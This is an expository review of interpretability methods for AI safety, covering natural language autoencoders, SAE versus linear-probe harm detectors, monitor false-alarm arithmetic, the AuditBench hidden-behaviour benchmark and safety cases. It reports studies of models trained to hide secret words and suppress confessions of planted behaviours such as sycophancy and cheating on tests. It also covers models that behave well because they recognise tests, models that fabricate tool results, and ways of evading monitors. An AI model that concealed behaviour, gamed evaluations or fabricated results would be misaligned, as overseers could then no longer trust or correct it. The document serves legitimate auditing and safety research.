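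*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) shows that the explanations natural language autoencoders (NLAs) give of a model's activations do more than restate the text. The study used copies of four models, with each copy trained to conceal a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). All the copies received identical prompts that contained none of these words. The explanations named a copy's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the text was the same, the difference must have come from the activations.

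Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, added and subtracted activations to make vectors that no text had produced, so the verbalizer had no source text to restate. In the classic example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" should give "queen". When they read the activations at the word itself, the explanations named the target word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. Both studies show that explanations can recover single words and concepts from an activation, but neither tests whether a sentence about what the model is deciding or planning is true.

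### Editing an explanation to steer the model

The best-known causal evidence for NLAs comes from a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 tends to end the next line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's explanations already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote one of them, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference $\Delta$ between the two results, and added it to the model's activation at the line break:

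$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}.$$

When $\alpha$ was 0.5 or more, the "rabbit" endings disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common. The researchers reported a success rate of about 50%, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 at the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme plan.

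A vector made from the word "mouse" might simply make the model more likely to write "mouse". To address this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another case, in which the user asks for a random odd number but the system prompt promises a reward for even ones. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered the model with the difference between the resulting vectors. This made odd answers more common, and it worked better than steering with a random vector. The original behaviour depended on small details of the set-up, though, and the researchers couldn't reproduce that behaviour on Anthropic's public service.

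Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits act on something that affects the model's choice. But they point out that the model might respond to the added vector as it would to being told in the prompt that even numbers bring a penalty. The edited state could then be a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a tendency to give certain answers, and steering would affect all three in the same way.

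The edits also depend mainly on the reconstructor, which could turn "mouse" and "rabbit" into a useful steering vector even if the original activation contained no rhyme plan. A researcher could check this by making the same edit in an explanation of an unrelated activation and using the result to steer the same couplet. If that worked equally well, the experiment would show that the reconstructor can steer the model, but would provide little evidence about whether the verbalizer had described the activation correctly. The random-vector control doesn't rule this out, because a random vector has no meaning.

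### Findings that other methods confirmed

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat explanations as sources of hypotheses and check them by other means. Three of their cases show how far such checks reach:

| Behaviour | Hypothesis from the explanations | Independent evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian | The model took the user for a native Russian speaker | Training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers | Whether the model represented the user's background or only the likely language of the answer |
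| A rigged tool returned 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491 | The model had worked out 491 beforehand and used that | An attribution graph, which estimates how SAE features affect an output, showed the earlier answer outweighing the tool's | Whether the explanations' references to deception describe an intention or a noticed mismatch |
| The model behaved well in safety tests | It suspected a test without saying so | Mentions of testing were more common in tests than in real use, and changed as expected with steering and with more realistic prompts | Whether the state is a belief about being tested or a response to artificial-looking prompts |

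The Russian case is the most impressive, because the explanations led researchers to a fault in the training data that they hadn't known about. In the third case, a transcript counted as "aware" if any of 50 sampled explanations referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. The measure can also miss awareness. In a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, it flagged fewer transcripts than were found by reading the model's own written remarks.

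These are selected cases, and the researchers don't report how many hypotheses from explanations were wrong. Šekrst and Geld add that independent checks are hardest to find for hidden goals and strategic deception, which people most want NLAs to detect.

### Scores that fall while reconstruction improves

Bazzani and Mossing built evaluations whose right answers they could establish without trusting the explanations. They trained their NLAs on Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, and tested three abilities that matter to someone investigating a model.

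To test latent knowledge, they chose facts about a text's author that Qwen might use to predict the next word but has trouble reporting: the age group of a blogger, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. They removed documents that gave the answer away. They asked Qwen for each fact in 32 wordings, giving it either the document or the NLA's explanations of a few activations. Qwen did better with the explanations than with the document for almost every wording.

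This is good evidence that explanations can reveal information that the model doesn't output unprompted, but some of that information may not have come from the activations. The warm start used summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, and the verbalizer may have learned from them to guess an author's background.

The hint test checks whether a judge can tell from an explanation of a model's activation why the model made a mistake. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen chose that wrong option, the hint counted as the cause if Qwen answered correctly once the mark was removed, but not if it gave the same wrong answer. A judge then read an explanation of the activation at the last square and estimated whether the hint had caused the error. A similar test in Anthropic's original study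 covered only whether the squares marked correct answers, which is a fact about the text, while this version concerns what the model would have done without the hint.

To test for fabrication, the researchers gave Qwen clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken. They kept the tasks in which it reliably made up the missing fact without admitting it, then used a judge to look for phrases such as "mock license records" in the explanations. The judge flagged only about 1% of explanations from honest transcripts, so these phrases do track fabrication. But they could appear because the data looks fake, even if Qwen doesn't represent its own answer as untrue. The scores were also too noisy to compare one NLA with another.

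The researchers next tried to reduce false claims by rewarding factual ones. After the usual 500 rounds of training, they ran 50 more in which Claude Opus 4.8 compared each explanation with the preceding text and with four sampled continuations. It gave a score $s$ from 1 to 9, which added

$$\beta\,\frac{s - 5}{4}$$

to the reward, so a 5 had no effect and a 1 cost as much as a 9 earned. The accuracy of checkable claims improved substantially. The only clear loss was in how often the explanations mentioned a concept that the researchers had injected into the activations.

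Applying a similar reward throughout training made the explanations vague instead of accurate. For an announcement about a Korean language programme at Cornell, the ordinary NLA's explanation included false links to Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The explanation from the NLA trained with the reward throughout described an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting", which is less likely to be false but also less informative.

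Even the short version doesn't address Šekrst and Geld's objection. The judge was instructed to neither reward nor penalize claims it couldn't check, including claims about the model's inner state. The reward can therefore make an explanation more accurate about the text without changing how reliable its account of the model's reasoning is. A reader who sees the checkable details improve may trust the rest more than the evidence warrants.

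The clearest sign that reconstruction is the wrong target is that two scores fell during training while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing averaged 12 runs, covering four versions of the method with three random seeds each. Every score rose sharply in the first 100 rounds, and the two declines came after that. One was on the test of a book's historical period. The other was on a test that gave Qwen mathematics problems to answer immediately, without written working, and checked whether the explanations mentioned a plausible solution technique. The researchers suggest that the activations contain this information but that it contributes too little to reconstruction, so content that contributes more displaces it.

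Scores for detecting secret words and injected concepts, by contrast, kept improving for most of the training. The hint and blogger-age scores stayed about level after the first 100 rounds and didn't respond to changes in the method, possibly because the activations carry little of that information. A higher FVE therefore doesn't show whether an NLA has become better or worse at a particular job. The mathematics score is also limited because the judge looked for a technique that would fit the problem and Qwen's answer, which may not be the technique Qwen used.

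### Checking a characterising claim

Šekrst and Geld propose that NLAs report identifying claims separately from characterising claims, and mark the characterising ones as hypotheses until they pass an intervention test. They also propose publishing the rate of false claims about the text and treating it as the minimum false-claim rate for claims that nobody can check. This is a cautious assumption, since nobody has measured whether the two rates are related.

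The suggested intervention test is to edit one characterising clause in an explanation and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) gives the clause no support. If it does, a researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behaviour changes as the clause predicts. For "the model is deciding to soften bad news", the edit might replace "soften" with "state bluntly", which should make the model's answers blunter. Because the reconstructor might produce a vector with this effect from the words alone, the researcher should repeat the edit in an explanation of an unrelated activation and steer with the resulting vector. The clause gains support only if the vector from the original explanation works clearly better.

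## Whether the finding is good enough for its stated use

A refusal feature can be repeatable, causal and correctly named, and still be a poor choice for a safety team. Whether the team should use it depends on which decision it would inform, what the team could use instead, and how much harm its mistakes would do. A false positive wastes an afternoon of an auditor's time, but the same mistake in a monitor on a live service may cut off thousands of innocent users.

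Developers mostly propose using internal features to monitor deployed models, audit models before release, and provide evidence for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting.

| Use | Decision | Natural baseline | What the evidence must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Which conversations to block or review | A probe trained on labelled examples, or another model reading the text | Catch rate and false-alarm rate on realistic traffic, including attempts to evade the monitor |
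| Auditing | Whether to release, retrain or investigate further | An auditor who can only talk to the model | That the tool leads auditors to real problems they would otherwise miss |
| Safety case | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | The same argument without the internal evidence | That the claim holds for the deployed version, and that the test would have detected a violation |

### An accurate monitor with mostly false alarms

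According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published by the UK's AI Security Institute, many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. One limit follows from arithmetic alone. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, and in 100 of them the user wants help with something seriously harmful. A probe catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Let $b$ be the share of conversations that are harmful, $s$ the share of harmful ones that the probe catches, and $f$ the share of harmless ones that it flags. The chance that an alarm is real is

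$$\frac{sb}{sb + f(1-b)} = \frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0094.$$

Each day, the probe raises 95 real alarms and 9,999 false ones. Accuracy is the wrong measure here because a monitor that never raised an alarm would classify 99.99% of conversations correctly, compared with the probe's 99%. Catching every harmful conversation would add only five real alarms, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false ones.

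Whether it is acceptable for only 1% of alarms to be real depends on what the service does with flagged conversations. If each review costs $2, the service spends about $20,000 a day, or roughly $210 for each harmful conversation it finds. That could be worth paying if the harm is serious enough. Automatically blocking every flagged conversation would be much harder to defend, because about 99% of them are harmless.

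A common remedy is to send the alarms to a slower, more expensive check. If that check confirms 90% of the real alarms and 2% of the false ones, about 86 real alarms and 200 false ones remain, so 30% of the final alarms are real. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If crime fiction triggers false alarms in both, the second will remove fewer of them.

Very low false-alarm rates are also hard to verify. When a detector raises no false alarms on $n$ harmless examples, the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 harmless examples with no false alarms, and the examples have to resemble the service's real traffic.

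### Sparse autoencoders against a linear probe

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of whether SAEs could improve on a simple detector. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. A prompt counted as harmful even if a jailbreak got the model to comply. They trained on four jailbreaks and tested on two others. The test also included harmless requests that quoted harmful text, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

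They expected SAEs to have an advantage on the new prompts. A probe that can use only a few interpretable latents should have less room to learn accidental patterns than one that uses the whole activation. The results went the other way:

- Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, on the new prompts as well as the old ones.
- A probe on a single latent couldn't even fit the training data.
- A probe on about 20 latents did well on prompts like those in training but clearly worse on the new ones.

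Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one on the original activation, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent.

The SAEs did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless datasets differed in formatting, for example in how often prompts ended in a bracket. The team removed these differences, which may have kept the linear probes from learning them. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods without SAEs were about as good at finding such flaws.

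DeepMind's team then lowered the priority of SAE research. Smith and colleagues say this result alone wouldn't have been enough to change their priorities, but that other groups had found similar problems with probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. They still expect SAEs to be useful for exploring mysterious failures.

The result is strong evidence against using these SAEs to detect harmful intent when labels are available, but weaker evidence that a linear probe is ready for deployment. The test on new prompts used 3,850 examples. Even if all of them had been harmless and the probe had flagged none, its true false-alarm rate could still have been 0.08%, or nearly 800 false alarms a day in the service above.

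### AuditBench

An auditor often doesn't know what to look for, so a test of auditing tools has to include working that out. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours and measured how often an AI agent could identify the behaviour with each tool.

All the main models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B. There are 14 behaviours, including flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and inventing citations about AI safety. The researchers trained each behaviour into four models, by combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of teaching the model not to confess:

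- **Teaching the behaviour.** Some models trained on conversations that demonstrated it. Others trained on 40,000 synthetic documents that described it.
- **Preventing confessions.** An automated attacker tried to get each model to admit its behaviour, and another model rewrote the successful cases to remove the admission. Some models trained only on the rewritten answers. Others used KTO, a method that also penalised the original confessions, and confessed less often.

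The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target model in every set-up, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another model judged that at least one guess was right. Each set-up had 16 runs per target.

Black-box tools use only the target's inputs and outputs. Prefilling forces the target to begin its answer with chosen words, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and text completion has it continue plain text outside the chat format. In the scaffolded versions, another model writes many varied inputs for the tool, runs them all and gives the agent the results. White-box tools read or change activations. The five are SAEs, two kinds of steering, activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations) and the logit lens,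 which converts a middle layer's activation directly into next-token predictions.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The plain tools gave no benefit, although they used the same techniques as the scaffolded ones. The scaffolding helped because it did work that agents tended to skip. Agents with plain text completion did not use it at all in two thirds of their runs. Agents with plain prefilling often prefilled words that the target would probably have chosen anyway.

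The scaffolded tools' advantage also depended on how the target models had learned their behaviours. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, presumably because continuing a document resembles their training. On models trained on demonstrations and then with KTO, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 tools did worse.

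The effect of white-box tools also depended on how the model was trained. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models without KTO, made almost no difference on demonstration-trained models without KTO, and lowered success by about 4 percentage points on both kinds of KTO model.

Whether a tool seems worth using can depend on what it is compared with. One of the document-trained models was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone. It succeeded in 8 runs with an SAE, whose active latents pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. However, it succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and text completion. A team with access to those tools would have little reason to choose the SAE for this model.

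AuditBench's scoring ignores wrong guesses, and all 56 models have planted behaviour. The benchmark therefore measures how often a tool leads an auditor to suspect the right behaviour, but not how often the tool would lead an auditor to flag a harmless model.

### Evidence that an agent cannot use

Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which surfaced good evidence in separate tests often failed to help the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap. It arises partly because the agent leaves some tools unused and partly because the output of others distracts it. For example, models steered towards honesty often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, and the agent spent its time on those confessions.

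Agents also sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE surfaced a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Agents also misread black-box evidence. Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool, plainly described a model that became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and agents mistook this for sycophancy.

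The number of feature activations also makes SAE output hard to review. Anthropic notes that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of them, many related to syntax or other matters irrelevant to safety. Its researchers have tried averaging the model's activations over a whole conversation turn before applying the SAE, which leaves far less to read.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model by late-2026 standards, so a stronger agent might narrow the gap. Until someone tests that, anyone who claims a feature is useful for auditing should specify who or what will read the feature.

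### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested activation-based tools on behaviours that nobody had planted in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026). They searched real user conversations for surprising answers, then edited the prompts to find out what caused them.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing a function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function adds `min` to a random whole number below `max`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. The parameter names caused most of these mistakes, since Gemma made only one in 30 attempts after the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b` and changed nothing else.

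Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a given edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. They labelled a claim true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed the rate by at most 15. The false claims were plausible because each came from a hypothesis the investigating agent had chosen to test. After filtering, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma and a similar set about the smaller Qwen3-8B.

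Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline condition, it read only the transcript and the claim. In the other conditions, it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an SAE or an NLA, which describes activations in English.

None of the tools detectably improved the predictor's AUROC, the chance that it gives a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one. Across all the settings tried on Gemma, the tools changed AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the predictor, and when Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimising each tool's prompts and settings.

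The predictor used the tools' outputs, but the answers they corrected were offset by others they made wrong. The outputs usually mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour, but didn't connect them. For edits that did change the behaviour, a judge found that the NLA's output explicitly said one caused the other for only 0.6% of claims. The predictor had to guess at a causal link because the two concepts appeared near each other, which it could already do from the transcript.

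The study excluded ablation, patching and steering, because anyone allowed to intervene could nearly run the experiment instead of predicting its result. The null result is therefore evidence against inferring from a list of active features which ones the model relied on, but not against causal tests of a feature.

### Do planted behaviours stand in for natural ones?

A planted behaviour may leave evidence that a natural one wouldn't. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its representations, which may make the model easier to audit.

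Karvonen and colleagues describe how an auditor can use a tool to find a secret word that developers have trained a model to keep. The auditor reads which concepts are active just before the model answers and picks out any that appear nowhere in the conversation. That strategy can't work for the `randomNum` mistake, because its cause, the parameter names, is already in the prompt. The auditor instead has to establish which of many ordinary features contributed to the mistake.

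Auditors of models with planted behaviours may also have the advantage of a clean model to compare against. Shone and Dunlap found hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models by comparing each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. A developer can do this for a problem introduced by a late round of training, but if a behaviour developed gradually throughout training, there is no clean earlier version of the model to use.

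Karvonen and colleagues contrast their null result with the "clear uplift" that similar tools gave in earlier audits of planted behaviours. In the NLA paper, for example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with NLAs beat the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. But white-box tools gave no clear benefit on three of AuditBench's four kinds of model, all of which had planted behaviours. The task also differs, since an AuditBench agent has to discover what is wrong with a model, whereas the predictor in the prompt-edit study has to judge a hypothesis it is given. Asking the prompt-edit question about AuditBench's models would separate the effect of planting the behaviour from the effect of changing the task.

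Some researchers reply that interpretability tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, not to judge them. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues took four case studies from the NLA paper and described only the behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, which had finished training before the paper appeared. Each model made its five best guesses at the cause, ten times per case. One case was the English prompt that received a Russian answer because of faulty training data. Opus 4.1 included the right cause in its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six. In each of the other three cases, both models did so in at least eight of ten attempts.

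This weakens the claim that the NLA found something nobody would have thought of. But the researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so they may have included the details that mattered. An investigator with a list of guesses would also still have to find out which one is right, and the NLA may have shortened that search.

The natural behaviours in the study aren't representative either. The researchers kept only those with a concrete cause, where a single edit could make a large difference. An investigator can just run the edit in those cases, and a full investigation costs about $1 to $2. Developers most need internal evidence for questions that may have no clean edit, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues treat failure on the easier questions as a bad sign for the harder ones, which is a reasonable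 but indirect inference.

### Pragmatists and their critics

Drawing on its experience with SAEs, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks. It now judges its work by "proxy tasks", which are measurable tasks chosen to track a goal that nobody can measure yet. A proxy is good if success on it would make the researchers believe they had come closer to the real goal. Better SAE reconstruction failed that test, because after months of improving it, the team couldn't tell what the improvement was good for. The team recommends starting with prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new methods only when those have failed.

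In an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's existing tests found no misaligned behaviour because the model had become good at recognising tests. When interpretability researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, stresses how crude the method was. The direction was the difference in activations between prompts about being in a test and prompts about talking to a real user. He also says that SAEs are good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but do worse than probes and steering vectors when researchers already know which concept they want.

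Critics doubt that success on a proxy will last. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly favourable review, warns of Goodhart's law: the harder researchers optimise a proxy, the more likely it is to drift away from the goal. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* is harsher, and argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric. Joshi and colleagues, whose three levels of causal evidence are discussed above, argue that a finding carries over to new conditions only if researchers have the causal evidence to support the wider claim.

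Neither the SAE experiment nor AuditBench settles the dispute between the pragmatists and the critics. In the SAE experiment, a linear probe generalised to new jailbreaks without any account of how the model recognises harm, and the supposedly more interpretable detector, which used SAE latents, did worse. That seems to favour the pragmatists, but nobody had shown that Gemma relied on those latents, so the experiment didn't compare a causal account with a mere correlate. In AuditBench, tools that worked on easy models failed on harder ones, as the critics would predict, but so did steering, which intervenes on the model directly.

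A direct test would compare two detectors on new kinds of input. Both would have equal scores on familiar data, but only one would be based on a feature that had passed the causal tests. If only that detector kept its accuracy, the result would support the critics. Without such results, the pragmatists have the better argument for monitoring, where a team can keep collecting fresh data and retesting, but the critics have the better one for claims about situations that nobody can test in advance. The Sonnet 4.5 audit falls between these cases. Anthropic learned from the 8% figure that its tests were unreliable, but using it to estimate behaviour in deployment requires showing that the edit did nothing except remove the model's suspicion that it was being tested. Steering can create the misbehaviour it seems to reveal, as AuditBench's false confessions show.

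Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction as DeepMind's. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had long aimed to understand networks' mechanisms fully and now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of what models compute. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved in incidents that include cyberattacks on real people and systems, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking".

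Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor that catches a few cases the other safeguards miss is still worth running, even if its explanations are often wrong, as long as nobody removes another safeguard because of it.

### Evidence in a safety case

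A safety case needs more than a useful tool. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. It lists seven kinds of evidence, including test results, expert judgement, data from operation and evidence about mechanisms. It also describes two difficulties that directly affect claims about internal features. AI systems often lack a stable ground truth, so developers argue instead that a system is no worse than some baseline. A supplier may also update the underlying model without the system owner's control, and a feature validated on the old version then needs validating again.

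A well-validated finding can count against the claim it is meant to support. Suppose a developer cites a well-validated refusal direction as evidence that a model with public weights will refuse to help with weapons. The direction does explain the refusals, but anyone with the weights can delete it, so the finding supports the opposite conclusion, that the safeguard is easy to remove. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who claims that a model lacks such knowledge would have to address that evidence.

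Both examples use internal evidence to find a problem, which is much easier than using it to show that there is none. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda, who is optimistic about using interpretability to "demonstrate misalignment" but says that "failure to do so tells us little."

AuditBench's numbers show how little. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and an audit detects such behaviours 58% of the time, the overall rate for the best tool. If the audit never accuses an innocent model, then after a clean result the remaining chance is

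$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.42}{0.10 \times 0.42 + 0.90} \approx 4.5\%.$$

If an audit's detection rate is 22%, the average across set-ups on the hardest models, a clean result lowers the chance of a problem only to 8%. Repeating the audit is of limited help because an agent tends to miss the same behaviours each time. AuditBench's agent, using only chat, identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but deference to mistaken users in only 17. Nobody knows the detection rate for natural behaviours in a frontier model, so a developer who cites a clean audit should also report how often the same procedure finds planted problems that are hard to detect.

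Standards for self-driving cars are more specific about the kind of evidence they require. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) derives 19 criteria from four documents: the ISO standards 26262 and 21448, the ISO specification PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles, and AMLAS, a guide to arguing that machine-learning components are safe. It then checks whether six kinds of explanation could, in principle, meet each criterion.

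ISO/PAS 8800 describes a chain in which a condition triggers a fault or weakness, which causes an error that spreads through the system. SHAP, a popular method that ranks a model's inputs by importance, can't provide such a chain because a ranking doesn't show what leads to what. A causal graph can represent the chain, though the graph may still be wrong.

| Stage | Does it require causal evidence? |
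|---|---|
| Identifying hazards | Yes: a path from condition to dangerous behaviour, with the size of the effect |
| Managing training data | Yes: which triggering conditions the data covers too thinly |
| Investigating incidents | Yes: the root cause as distinct from its symptoms |
| Monitoring in operation | No: a fast and regularly updated warning signal is enough |

Causal methods also had no advantage in the other three stages, which cover setting safety requirements, developing the model and verifying it. These conclusions depend partly on how one reads the standards, which call for cause-and-effect analysis without naming a statistical framework. Priyadershi and colleagues took this to mean evidence from interventions, and they acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less.

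The criteria support different standards of evidence for different uses of internal features. A probe that detects only a correlate of danger can still serve as an alarm, but establishing the cause of an accident would require an intervention showing that the feature led to the error.

An explanation can have the right form and still be wrong. Priyadershi and colleagues fitted a causal graph to data from a driving model on 1,996 real clips altered with seven kinds of disturbance, such as fog, rain and darkness. The graph linked only three of the seven to changes in the car's planned path, but simply comparing the altered clips with the originals showed that all seven had an effect. An engineer who submitted the graph would have met the formal requirement for a causal chain, even though the graph omitted the effects of fog and rain.
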